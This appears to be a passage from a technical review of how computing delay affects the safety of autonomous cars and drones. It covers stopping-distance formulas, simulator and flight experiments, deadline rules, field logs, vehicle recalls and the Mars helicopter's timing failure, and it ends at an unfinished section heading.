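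Yu and colleagues applied this condition to PerceptIn's shuttles, which travel at 5.6 m/s and brake at 4 m/s². Including about 20 ms of delay from the data bus and the brakes, a shuttle needs 5.0 m to stop at the average computing time of 164 ms and 8.2 m at the worst recorded time of 740 ms.

A late result therefore matters only for obstacles that first appear between 5 and 8.2 m away, where the average run is fast enough to stop the shuttle in time but the slowest may not be. Even the slowest run is fast enough for obstacles that appear farther away, and the average run is too slow for closer ones.

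The same condition gives the speed of the collision. If the delay exceeds the longest tolerable delay by L, the vehicle lacks v × L of braking distance and hits the obstacle at

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × L)

If the shuttle brakes 10 ms too late, it hits the obstacle at 0.7 m/s, and if it brakes 100 ms too late, it hits at 2.1 m/s. With the 740 ms run and an obstacle 5 m away, it would hit at 5.0 m/s, hardly slower than before it braked. Impact speed grows with the square root of the lateness, so the first few milliseconds add the most speed per millisecond.

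Solving the stopping condition for the delay gives T = D/v − v/(2a), which falls quickly as speed rises. The table assumes an obstacle 20 m away and the same brakes.

| Speed | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s (22 km/h) | 2.58 s |
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 1.50 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 0.75 s |
| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | 0.17 s |
| 13 m/s (47 km/h) | none, because braking alone takes 21 m |

A fixed deadline of 100 ms is therefore far stricter than necessary at 8 m/s, and meeting it does not help at 13 m/s. Slowing from 12 to 10 m/s adds 0.58 s to the tolerable delay, which is more time than most faster computers would save.

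The condition leaves out several factors that reduce the tolerable delay. An obstacle can appear just after the camera takes a picture, which adds as much as one frame interval to the delay. On a slippery road where the shuttle brakes at only 2 m/s², braking alone takes 7.8 m instead of 3.9 m. The obstacle may also be moving towards the vehicle.

Safety measures can lengthen the delay too. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, calculated how protection against random hardware errors would affect a vehicle with the shuttle's speed and brakes. Running every program twice raised the computing time to 347 ms and the stopping distance to 6.05 m. Regularly saving the programs' state, so that they can restart after an error, raised the figures to 610 ms and 7.56 m. Combining software checks on perception with duplicate hardware for planning and control kept them to 173 ms and 5.05 m.

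*DrivingBench* (2026) had four general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla. With Astra, the fastest model, the car travelled a median of about 4 m between capturing a camera image and accepting the resulting command. The median time from the model's previous request to its next motion command was 4.9 s, so the test was possible only because the car drove slowly.

### The highest safe speed of a drone

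A drone's designer usually knows the sensing range d and wants to know how fast the drone may fly. Setting the stopping distance equal to d gives a quadratic equation, v² + 2aTv − 2ad = 0, whose positive solution is

v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

If a drone can sense obstacles 4.5 m away and brakes at 4 m/s², it could fly at up to 6 m/s without any delay and still stop in time. A delay of 100 ms lowers that speed to 5.6 m/s, and a delay of 871 ms lowers it to 3.5 m/s. Cutting the delay from 871 to 100 ms adds about 2 m/s, while removing the last 100 ms adds only 0.4 m/s.

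Wan and colleagues measured the 871 ms in *MAVBench* (2019), a drone simulator that uses the same relation between response time and top speed. They also tested the fault protection described above, which lengthened the delay.

| Computing time | Highest safe speed by the formula | Average speed reported |
|---|---|---|
| 871 ms | 3.5 m/s | 2.79 m/s |
| 1,201 ms | 2.9 m/s | 2.51 m/s |
| 1,924 ms | 2.1 m/s | 2.14 m/s |
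| 3,458 ms | 1.2 m/s | 1.75 m/s |

The braking rate is an assumption, so small differences mean little, but no braking rate would resolve the conflict in the last row. At 1.75 m/s, a drone crosses its 4.5 m sensing range in 2.6 s, before a computer with a 3.5 s delay responds. Either those flights were faster than the stopping condition allows, or the simulator did not count the whole delay.

Flight tests support the formula more directly. For *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022), Krishnan, Wan and colleagues built four quadcopters that had to stop before an obstacle 3 m away. They flew each drone five times at each speed and called a speed safe only if no flight overshot. The formula's predicted safe speeds were 5.1% to 9.5% higher than the measured ones, so a designer should treat them as upper limits. Safe speed also depends on weight, because a heavier drone accelerates and brakes less sharply.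 An extra 50 g lowered one drone's predicted safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 m/s, so the weight of a backup computer can lower a drone's safe speed even if the computer adds no delay.

Krishnan and colleagues use the time between decisions as T, which makes the calculated speed too high when several images are in progress at once. The drone that ran four copies of its position network got ten estimates a second, but each was 0.40 s old. The formula gives 5.6 m/s with T = 0.1 s and 4.6 m/s with T = 0.40 s.

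The clearest flight data on computing speed come from very small drones. In *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*, Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2021) flew a 27 g quadrotor whose network estimates a steering angle and the probability of a collision. They ran it at two clock settings, one that saves energy and one that runs fastest. In the braking test, a cardboard sheet appeared in the drone's path, leaving it 1.5 m to stop. In the other tests, the drone followed a path with a bend.

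| Test | Fastest success at 8.7 images/s | Fastest success at 12.8 images/s |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for the sheet | 1.41 m/s | 1.65 m/s |
| 45° bend | 1.29 m/s | 1.47 m/s |
| 90° bend | 0.49 m/s | 0.59 m/s |

Processing 47% more images a second allowed the drone to fly 14% to 20% faster. The braking results fit the stopping condition if the drone took five or six images to respond and then braked at about 2 m/s². A delay that long is plausible because the software smooths the network's output over several images before it changes the speed. But two measurements are too few to test a calculation with two unknowns, and the researchers raised the target speed in coarse steps.

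The faster setting barely reduced flight time, since the added computer board used at most 1.64% of the drone's power. Delay was not the only limit on speed. In a 110 m corridor at the faster setting, all five flights succeeded at 1.72 m/s, four of five at 1.96 m/s and one of five at 2.29 m/s. Niculescu and colleagues explain that the drone tilts so far forward at high speed that its camera mostly films the floor.

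A drone can also dodge instead of stopping. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, threw balls at a quadrotor with a radar. To get out of the way, the drone has to start moving when the ball is still farther away than

R + v × (T + √(2y/a))

Here v is the speed at which the drone and the ball approach each other, R is the clearance the drone needs, and y is how far it has to move sideways at acceleration a. The square root is the time this movement takes, about 0.33 s in these tests. Processing a radar reading took about 14 ms on a Raspberry Pi, and the software needed a median of 61 ms more to decide that the ball was a threat. At the highest closing speed, 14.6 m/s, and with a clearance of 0.8 m, the drone has to react when the ball is 6.7 m away. Processing the radar reading accounts for only 0.2 m of this.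 If it took 871 ms, the drone would have to react at about 19 m.

All 39 outdoor manoeuvres succeeded. The system used no neural network for detection, and its designers concluded that sensing range, velocity estimates and the drone's agility matter more than a few milliseconds of sensor delay. They calculated that with a 2 m range and an acceleration of 10 m/s², a 26 ms sensor delay allows a speed of 3.38 m/s and a 7 ms delay allows 3.49 m/s. Delay is still the main limit for a drone with a delay of 0.4 or 0.9 s, but it stops being so once it is short compared with the duration of the manoeuvre.

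### A driving network with added delay

The formulas describe one emergency at a time, but a car also steers continuously, and each late command affects the view used to choose the next one. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, published in May 2026 by Qitao Weng and Heechul Yun, measured this effect by adding delay to a simulated car.

The network receives one camera image and the car's speed and directly produces steering, throttle and brake commands. It accepts images at full size or at 75% of the width and height, which takes less computation. Both sizes use the same weights except in the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network according to their typical average and spread and have a separate version for each size. Weng and Yun started from an existing driving network and retrained its image-processing part on 50,000 images, without the original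 designers' data.

They then drove it in the CARLA driving simulator, on two routes in a town used in the original training and two in a new town. They ran each route at three traffic levels, from empty streets to a target of 20 vehicles and 40 pedestrians, for a total of 12 runs per setting. They added delay by having the simulator keep applying the old command for a set time after the network had produced a new one.

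| Added delay | New command every | Routes completed | Runs with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 ms | 50 or 100 ms | 92–100% | 0–25% |
| 150 ms | 150 ms | clearly fewer | sharp rise |
| 200 ms | 200 ms | 0–8% | 83–100% |

The ranges cover both image sizes and two ways of retraining the network. Weng and Yun describe a "cliff" at about 150 ms, though the number of completed routes did not fully collapse until 200 ms.

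From 100 ms upwards, the researchers lengthened the time between commands together with the delay. The car therefore had both older and fewer commands, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. At the 200 ms setting, each command is 200 ms old when the car starts to apply it and 400 ms old when the next one replaces it. At the 50 ms setting, the ages are 50 and 100 ms. Lengthening both together is realistic for a computer that handles one image at a time, but not for one that works on several at once.

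Twelve runs per setting is also a small sample. A setting with no collisions in 12 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 22%. The difference between 100 and 200 ms is far too large to be chance, but the exact threshold is uncertain.

Delay also has to be weighed against accuracy. With the smaller images, the car ran many more red lights because the lights became too small to recognise reliably, while lane keeping barely suffered. Weng and Yun tried switching to full-size images within 5 m of a traffic light and back to small ones 15 m after it. Compared with small images alone, this cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 at delays of 50 to 100 ms, and from 43 to 17 at delays of 100 to 150 ms. There were no collisions in either case. The switching relied on knowing exactly where the lights were, which a car could get from a map.

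### How far a 150 ms threshold carries over

The 150 ms threshold is specific to one network and to the speeds and routes of one test. PerceptIn's shuttles carry passengers with an average computing time above 150 ms, and Sony Honda designed its car for 350 ms. Other networks in the same simulator respond to delay very differently.

*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that plans with a small, fast network while a large one interprets the scene in the background. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested UniAD, a large network that handles perception, prediction and planning. Both papers used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes with difficult traffic situations in CARLA, and both made the time between decisions depend on the delay. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, reduced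 for each violation or collision.

| Delay | SWIFT's driving score | UniAD's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 37.55 |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 33.50 |
| 1,000 ms | 11.32 | 32.85 |

SWIFT lost 85% of its score between 100 ms and 1 s, and UniAD lost 13%. UniAD scored much lower than SWIFT at 100 ms but almost three times as high at 1 s. UniAD probably fails many of these routes for reasons unrelated to timing, so a longer delay has less effect on its score. The two groups also injected the delay in slightly different ways. Neither set of scores shows a sudden drop at 150 ms, although the delays tested with SWIFT were spaced widely enough that one could have been missed.

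Driving style also affects how much delay a car can tolerate. Ji and colleagues found that VAD, a network that handled about 9.5 images a second on their computer, lost a quarter of its usual score when the simulator stopped waiting for it. They attribute the loss to VAD's faster, more aggressive driving. This is consistent with the stopping condition, under which a faster car can tolerate less delay. TCP, a light network that kept up with 20 images a second, lost almost nothing.

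*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* added up to 300 ms of delay to a simulated copy of its miniature car. The car drives at 0.15 m/s, so it travels only 4.5 cm in 300 ms. A delay of 27 ms, the measured delay of the camera link, raised the simulated car's average distance from the centre line by about 10%, from 2.2 to 2.4 cm. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) measured a lane-keeping system that receives video over Wi-Fi. Across 30 runs at each setting, performance fell more than proportionally as delay increased, and adding delay to the commands ended more runs early.

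A drone that has to stay level can go from stable to unstable with a small increase in delay. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) reports that one controller followed a circle with a delay of 60 ms but became unstable at 70 ms. The paper notes that the threshold would differ with another controller, flight path or definition of failure.

The harm a late result does also depends on the program that receives it. A steering command is valid for only one moment, whereas a planned path can still be followed if it arrives late. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) set up a comparison on a real vehicle between two controllers that received identical plans. The planning network needed a median of 1.03 s per plan, and preparing the images and passing on the plan added almost 0.5 s, so the network met its 1.2 s deadline on inference time but missed it end to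 end. One controller chose a speed and a curve when a plan arrived and held them until the next. The other compared the newest plan with the vehicle's current position every 10 ms, so it could correct for the distance covered while the plan was being made. Neither can steer around a person who was not in the image used to make the plan.

### Which results are late, and how many in a row

Because late results can come in bursts, real-time engineers also use "weakly hard" rules, which allow at most m late results in any k consecutive runs. If vₜ is 1 when run t is late and 0 when it is on time, the rule is

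vₜ + vₜ₊₁ + … + vₜ₊ₖ₋₁ ≤ m for every t

If a rule allows at most m late results in any k, a hard deadline is the special case m = 0. *REPOSE* (2026) uses this form and records results as a string in which 1 means on time and 0 means late. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) instead requires at least m results on time in any k. "At most 1 late in any 5" and "at least 4 on time in any 5" are the same rule, but m is 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so engineers have to check which definition a supplier is using.

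Consider two strings of 20 results, each with four late ones:

- Pattern A: 11110111101111011110
- Pattern B: 11111111111111110000

Both have a miss rate of 20%. Suppose they come from a PerceptIn shuttle that gets ten commands a second, and that the shuttle can't use a late result and has to wait for the next one that arrives on time. The shuttle's normal delay, including the data bus and brakes, is 184 ms, and each consecutive late result adds another 100 ms.

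| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 late in any 5 | yes | no |
| Most late results in a row | 1 | 4 |
| Longest delay | 284 ms | 584 ms |
| Distance needed to stop | 5.5 m | 7.2 m |

With P for the time between results, the number of late results in a row that a vehicle can tolerate is the largest whole number s for which

s ≤ (D/v − v/(2a) − T) / P

The shuttle can tolerate three for an obstacle 7 m away and none for one 5 m away. If the shuttle had no radar path, a burst of 16, the longest Kang recorded on an Orin Nano, would raise its stopping distance to about 14 m.

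For braking, only the longest run of late results matters. Steering also depends on how many on-time results come between runs, because the car drifts a little during each run and needs fresh results to get back to its lane. "At most 3 late in any 4" and "at most 3 late in any 30" both allow three late results in a row, but after such a run the first guarantees at least one on-time result and the second at least 27. Zhang and Mueller use the second kind of limit, allowing three lost images in any 30. This allowance is least safe when someone has just stepped into the road, because neighbouring images then differ most.

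A limit on the age of the newest result is stronger than any of these rules. If the age never exceeds its limit, no run counts as late, and every rule holds for any m and k. An age limit suits a vehicle better than counting misses, because the stopping condition depends on age. It is also harder to guarantee, and a method that only keeps the long-run total of violations small can't ensure that any particular result will be on time.

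### Steady delay and varying delay

A controller can correct for a delay of known length. If a car drives at 15 m/s and its results are always 0.3 s old, the software can get the positions of stationary objects right by moving them 4.5 m closer before it plans. If the delay instead varies between 0.1 and 0.5 s around the same average, this fixed correction can be wrong by 3 m. Time stamps solve part of this problem by showing how old a result is when it arrives, and LNN-Fly used the true time step in this way. But time stamps don't help when a controller has to choose a command now and the delay before it takes effect is unknown.

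According to *Scheduling Analysis of UAV Flight Control Workloads on PREEMPT_RT Linux* (2026), variation in delay, or jitter, may also force engineers to use gentler control settings, so the drone corrects its errors more slowly even when the timing is good. In a control loop that runs 250 times a second, waits of more than about 0.5 ms for the processor can make a drone unstable, according to the same paper.

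*Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (November 2026) simulates a drone with more actuators than it needs, which must keep its readiness to manoeuvre above a set minimum. The simulations first used steady delays of 2 to 40 ms, then added variation of up to 4 ms. On one of two missions, two methods that did not predict the effect of the delay let readiness fall below the minimum at 40 ms. The new method, which does predict it, kept readiness above the minimum in all 200 runs.

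The software, which was designed to predict across the delay, needed its fallback, a more cautious way of choosing commands, only when the delay varied. With a steady delay, it never used the fallback, even at 40 ms. With 4 ms of variation, it used the fallback in 11% of steps at a 2 ms delay and in 35% at 40 ms. At least for this software, a long, steady delay was therefore easier to handle than a short, varying one.

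Variation in delay does less harm if the delay stays well inside the range the controller can tolerate. *Actuator-Aware Observer Inputs for Cascade ADRC of Quadrotors Under Rotor Lag* (2026) simulated 240 flights with controllers designed for measurements 5 ms old. The actual age either varied smoothly between 0 and 10 ms or rose to 20 ms for 0.2 s every 2 s, and no flight failed. Even the bursts stayed below the steady delay of 23 to 25 ms at which, according to a separate calculation, the paper's new controllers become unstable. An ordinary controller was stable up to 30 ms, the longest delay in the calculation. The new controllers follow their path more accurately in normal conditions but tolerate less unexpected delay.

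Measured delays can be harder for a controller to tolerate than invented ones. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (2026) reports flights in which a simulator replayed delays recorded from the controllers themselves. Three of the controllers failed, one after 3.56 s. A replay alone can't show whether a steady delay with the same average would also have made them fail.

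For cars, the closest comparison comes from Ji and colleagues, who first ran UniAD at fixed rates. They then timed each inference as it ran and let the simulated traffic move for that long while the car repeated its last command. With these varying inference times, UniAD averaged 2.31 decisions a second and scored 30.69, lower than at any fixed rate. It had scored 32.85 at one decision a second, 33.50 at two and 35.59 at three.

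Chance may explain part of this small difference, because scores at neighbouring fixed rates went up and down by about two points. The simulator also rounded delays down to steps of 50 ms, so it treated a 130 ms inference as 100 ms and somewhat understated the harm.

The researchers found a likely cause. When UniAD predicts that another road user may occupy the car's path, it runs an extra step that adjusts the plan to avoid a collision. This step can take more than 150 ms and runs mostly when there is an obstacle ahead. Removing the module that triggers it raised the score by 17%, to about 36, close to the scores at fixed rates. UniAD was therefore slowest in the scenes where the stopping condition leaves the least time.

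This weakens a common argument for tolerating rare late results. If slow runs fell on random frames, a car with 1% slow runs would have a 1% chance of a slow run at the moment a pedestrian steps out. If obstacles cause the slow runs, the chance is much higher than 1%. It also only partly supports isolation, because reserved hardware would not have shortened a step that was slow by itself.

The test still doesn't show whether variation alone is harmful, because the slow runs came at the worst moments. Researchers could check by recording a network's inference times, shuffling them, and driving the same routes with the slow runs on random frames. The score would probably recover if the harm came from the timing of the slow runs, and stay low if it came from the variation itself.

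## Late computing recorded in vehicles and aircraft in service

Most of the measurements so far come from laboratories, recordings and simulators. There is much less evidence from vehicles in use, and it consists mainly of a field study by one robotaxi company, several car recalls and flight data from a helicopter on Mars.

### Pony.ai's test drives

*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analyses three months of logs from the robotaxi company Pony.ai's routine road tests. The logs cover more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles (3,200 km). For each sensor frame, the data include the latency of every program, the total response time, the load on the processors and memory, the obstacles nearby, and the car's speed and acceleration.

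The cars relied mainly on a lidar that completed a scan every 100 ms. Perception took 74% of the response time, and lidar accounted for most of that. Many of the programs, including slow ones, were not neural networks, and the GPU had its own memory. The study is therefore evidence about late perception in general, not about neural networks competing for resources on one system on a chip.

Zhao and colleagues report "several safety emergencies" in which a car had to brake hard because lidar perception was slow. They don't say how many there were and describe only one in detail. A white SUV crossed a junction at high speed just as the Pony.ai car was about to enter it. The software recognised the SUV within one lidar interval and the car braked hard. Zhao and colleagues write that the cars would have collided if perception had taken slightly longer. The computer was just fast enough, so the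 incident doesn't show what happens when a result is late.

In the logs, the longest latencies typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, because close and densely packed obstacles reflect more laser light and so produce more data to process. UniAD's slow runs in the simulator followed the same pattern. Delays also built up from one frame to the next, so the total response time rose much faster once lidar perception took longer than 100 ms.

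A frame counted as late if lidar perception took more than 100 ms, which is not dangerous on an empty road. Late frames came either a few at a time or in unbroken runs of more than 100. At ten frames a second, such a run lasts over 10 s, far longer than the burst of 16 frames that Kang recorded on a Jetson. A run that long suggests that the computer had too much work for the scene, rather than random slowdowns. To shorten these runs, Zhao and colleagues designed software that moves programs between the CPU and the GPU, but it acts only after 100 late frames in a row, or 10 s.

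Later published field data seem to be scarce. Gog and colleagues used the Apollo recordings to study running times, not emergencies.

### The safety score

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the road tests that average latency, tail latency, maximum latency and counts of missed deadlines are all inaccurate measures of danger. As in the stopping condition, the danger depends on the delay in a particular frame and the car's situation at that moment. A percentile computed over a whole drive does not show which delays occurred in which situations.

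Their alternative, the safety score, builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS assumes the worst about the response time t, namely that the car keeps accelerating until it reacts. The distance it then needs is

d_min = αt² + βt + γ

with α = a₊/2 + a₊²/(2a₋), β = v + v × a₊/a₋ and γ = v²/(2a₋). Here v is the car's speed, a₊ is its strongest acceleration during the response, and a₋ is the braking it can count on. The last term, γ, is the ordinary braking distance. The full RSS formula also allows for the other vehicle's movement, but this γ leaves that out, so the equation as printed describes a stationary obstacle.

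The score compares this distance with the actual distance d:

score = σ × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] if t < θ, and η × [the same bracket] otherwise

- θ is the response time at which the car needs exactly the distance it has. The 2019 paper calls it a minimum time, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety Score*, call it a maximum, which fits the equation.
- The bracket equals d − d_min, the number of metres the car has to spare, or is short of if the result is negative.
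- σ is the reward for each spare metre, and η is the penalty for each missing one. The designer chooses both. In the curve that Zhao and colleagues consider realistic, σ is 0.05 and η is 0.1.
- t is the sum of the latencies of the safety-critical programs in that frame, each adjusted for the way its delays build up.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 m away, with a₊ = 2 m/s² and a₋ = 4 m/s². Then α = 1.5, β = 15 and γ = 12.5, so θ = 0.48 s.

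| Response time | Distance needed | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 17.1 m | 2.9 m to spare | +0.14 |
| 0.48 s | 20.0 m | none | 0 |
| 0.60 s | 22.0 m | 2.0 m short | −0.20 |
| 0.90 s | 27.2 m | 7.2 m short | −0.72 |

If the car holds its speed while it responds, a₊ is zero and θ rises to 0.75 s, which is the longest delay the stopping condition allows in the same case. The safety score is therefore the stopping condition with a more pessimistic assumption about the car's speed during the response and a weight for each metre.

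Zhao and colleagues compared the safety score with the usual measures across different ways of assigning programs to the CPU and GPU. Among the five assignments they show, the safety score, tail latency, average latency and maximum latency each favoured a different one. This disagreement doesn't show that the safety score is right. To support the score, they say it matched the probability of collisions in their simulator, but they publish no collision figures.

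Calculating the score also requires the distance to the obstacle, which the car doesn't know until it detects the obstacle. An engineer can calculate the score afterwards from a recording, but the car can't use it to predict that it is about to fail to detect a pedestrian. Averaging the score over a drive can also hide a near miss, because spare metres on quiet roads offset it. Zhao and colleagues find the same fault with average latency.

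### Recalls of cars on the road

Carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and usually explain the cause. The closest match to an overloaded perception computer is a Ford recall from March 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* (2026) describes a camera image processing module in some Ford and Lincoln SUVs that can have a "computational overload" and then restart when it tracks many moving objects in dense traffic.

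Ford's dealer notice *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2026) states that each restart interrupts the rear-view image and driver-assistance features, including pre-collision assist, for less than a second. Repeated restarts can disable them for longer. Ford first listed 339,619 vehicles and reduced the number to 254,640 a day later, according to TFLcar's *Nearly 255,000 Ford and Lincoln SUVs Recalled* (2026).

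Ford took a year to decide on the recall. In March 2025 its engineers noticed more warranty claims from fleets of Lincoln Aviators. They eventually reproduced the restart on the road, but not reliably, because it happened only in very specific surroundings. The incidents were concentrated in certain cities and among chauffeured cars. In April 2025 Ford judged the risk acceptable, with 0.9 cases per 1,000 Aviators of that model year. It reopened the case in March 2026, after collecting more data and meeting with the regulator several times. Ford knows of no accidents, and suspects that an unidentified factor in how the vehicles were built also contributes to the restarts.

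This case differs from contention between neural networks. Ford blames the amount of tracking work in a busy scene, and mentions neither neural networks nor other programs competing for the chip. The module's output also disappeared briefly instead of arriving late. Reserving hardware would not have helped if the tracking alone was too much for the module. Ford's software update is meant to prevent the restarts, but TFLcar points out that Ford hasn't explained how well driver assistance will work in the same traffic after the update.

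A Tesla recall of 11,728 cars in October 2021 involved neural networks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) attributes the fault to a software update that broke communication between two chips when a car woke from a mode in which one chip sleeps. The video networks on that chip then ran "less consistently than expected" and could produce negative speeds for other vehicles. Some cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, knew of no crashes, and began sending out a corrected version two days after the faulty one.

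Tesla does not explain how irregular runs led to negative speeds. A network that estimates speed from successive images could go wrong if the time between them differs from the assumed interval, much as LNN-Fly's flight network did worse with a fixed time step. The irregular runs came from a wake-up fault rather than competition for the chip, but the case is still relevant to designs that brake whenever perception is in doubt, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

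A larger Tesla recall in May 2022 covered 129,960 cars whose infotainment CPU might not cool enough during fast charging or preparation for it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-296* (2022). The CPU could then slow down or restart, making the centre screen lag or go blank. The driver could lose the rear-view image, warning lights and the controls for choosing drive or reverse. Tesla estimated that 1% of the cars had the defect.

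According to Tesla's *Chronology of Defect Determination* (2022), engineers first noticed thermal throttling in the processor for the screen during a routine heat test in December 2021. By May 2022 Tesla had 59 warranty claims and 59 field reports that might be related, and knew of no crashes. A software update improved the temperature control. The delay came from throttling rather than contention, and Tesla mentions no slowdown in a neural network or driving function. But the case confirms that throttling happens in production cars, not only in the heat chambers and simulations of the earlier tests.

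Two recalls in 2026 also concerned the rear-view image. Ford recalled 849,310 vehicles because a module could overheat and shut down, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Rearview camera image may not display* (2026). Tesla recalled 218,868 cars, according to AutoSoft Today's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026). Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* describes a start-up fault that could keep the image from appearing for up to 11 s after the car powered up. The fault violated a US standard that requires the image within two seconds of shifting into reverse, whether or not a delay hurts anyone.

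Recalls of driverless cars tend to concern wrong predictions. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles because the software could misjudge how a towed vehicle would move (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Ads software error may cause crash*, 2024). A Zoox recall concerned predictions about another vehicle that approaches slowly from the side and stops (Car Complaint Data, 2025). Cruise recalled 80 vehicles that might wrongly predict another car's path during a left turn or be "insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change (Vehicle Safety Recalls, *Software may cause improper ads response*, 2022). Either a late result or a poor decision made on time could make a car insufficiently reactive, and the recall summary doesn't distinguish between them.

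### The Mars helicopter's sixth flight

On 22 May 2021, a timing failure made NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity sway as it flew over Mars at a height of 10 m and a speed of 4 m/s. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Ingenuity's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains the failure.

Ingenuity estimated its motion from sensors that measure acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements add up, so it corrected the estimate with a camera that photographed the ground 30 times a second. The software used each image's time stamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear, then compared the prediction with the image. About 54 s into the flight, one image was lost and every later image carried a wrong time stamp, so the software kept correcting errors that didn't exist. Ingenuity tilted by more than 20 degrees and its power use spiked, but it landed within about 5 m of its target.

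Grip doesn't give the size of the error, but if the timestamps were wrong by exactly one image, it was 33 ms, in which the helicopter flew 13 cm. Even a small error can disturb a controller if it persists. Ingenuity survived partly because its designers had left a wide stability margin that allowed for timing errors. It also ignored the camera during the last part of the descent, so the swaying stopped before it touched down.

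A month later, NASA's *Flight 8 Success, Software Updates, and Next Steps* (2021) gave a likely cause. The team's hypothesis was that taking 13-megapixel colour pictures loaded the CPU so heavily that the computer occasionally dropped a navigation image. The team took no colour pictures on the next two flights and planned an update to detect and correct mismatched time stamps.

If the hypothesis is right, picture-taking and navigation, rather than neural networks, were competing for the aircraft's computer. The harm came from wrong time stamps on images that kept arriving, so a check that counted only late results could have missed it.

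Ingenuity also had a timing problem on the ground, where a watchdog circuit that checked whether the flight controller met strict timing limits sometimes stopped the helicopter before take-off. Until a software update in June 2021, the team expected to repeat 15% of its attempts. Strict enforcement kept the helicopter on the ground when its timing was in doubt, but it would be a poor response in mid-air. Ingenuity's last flight ended in a hard landing for a different reason, which NASA found was that the navigation system couldn't detect enough features on the ground to track.

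### What crash reports leave out

Crash investigations rarely examine the timing of the vehicle's computer. The US National Transportation Safety Board studied two crashes in which Fords hit other vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. It found that neither the driver nor the driver-assistance system braked or steered just before impact in either crash, and it listed drunk driving and weak federal oversight among the safety issues. The record would be the same whether the system never detected the vehicles or detected them too late.

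NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use, with video, event recorders and data logs for many of them. It identified a pattern of hazards that an attentive driver would have seen, a finding about drivers rather than the cars' computers. If late computing had contributed to 1% of those crashes, that would be about ten cases, and investigators would probably have classed them as failures to detect unless the logs held the timing of individual frames.

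US and European reporting and recording rules don't appear to cover computing time. Under an order first issued in 2021 and last amended in 2025, NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Companies don't have to report hard braking that avoids a crash, as at Pony.ai, and the reporting form doesn't appear to require computing time. In Europe, UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to log events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. EU rules also require new cars to carry a recorder that stores speed and braking in the seconds before a crash. Neither European rule lists computing time among the required data.

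The small number of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that delay is harmless. It does suggest that long and frequent failures are uncommon in production cars, because drivers notice a blank screen or a warning light and complain. Ford's investigation began with warranty claims for functions that stayed off until a dealer repaired them. A detection that arrives 0.3 s late causes no warning light, and in a car with driver assistance the driver may brake first without knowing that the computer was slow. Driverless cars and drones don't have that backup, and Pony.ai's logs suggest that slow frames occur when delay matters most.

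Engineers could collect the missing evidence by having each car store two 8-byte timestamps ten times a second, one for the image and one for the command based on it. This would take less than 0.6 megabytes per hour. Investigators could then tell whether a car braked late because its computer was slow or because its software had misjudged the scene.

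## Whether faster chips or remote servers remove the problem

A chip that ran every network in a tenth of its deadline could absorb most of the delays described so far. A run that took three times as long as usual would still finish before its deadline, and engineers would have much less need for partitions, smaller networks or backups. A powerful server near the road might provide the same margin without the weight and heat of a bigger onboard computer.

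### How accelerators met the first 100 ms budget

Lin and colleagues based their 100 ms budget on earlier studies of human reaction times. Drivers took 600 ms to react when they expected an interruption and 850 ms when they didn't. A typical driver needed 0.96 s to release the accelerator and 2.2 s to reach full braking. The fastest human actions take 100 to 150 ms. Lin and colleagues wanted the car to react faster than that, so they allowed 100 ms for processing and required a new result at least every 100 ms. Mobileye and Udacity, an online school that built its own self-driving car, had published similar targets.

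The figure therefore describes human reflexes and isn't directly related to stopping distance. A car that takes 300 ms to react is still about twice as fast as an alert driver.

In 2018 an ordinary multicore CPU could not meet the 100 ms budget. Lin and colleagues moved detection, tracking and localization to accelerators and cut the whole system's tail latency by a factor of 169 with GPUs, 93 with custom chips built for these tasks, and 10 with FPGAs. The best accelerated designs met the budget even in their slowest runs, though the GPUs' power use shortened the car's driving range. They also examined how much of the remaining time higher-resolution cameras would use up, since sharper images improve accuracy but need more computation.

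### Models that see, reason and act

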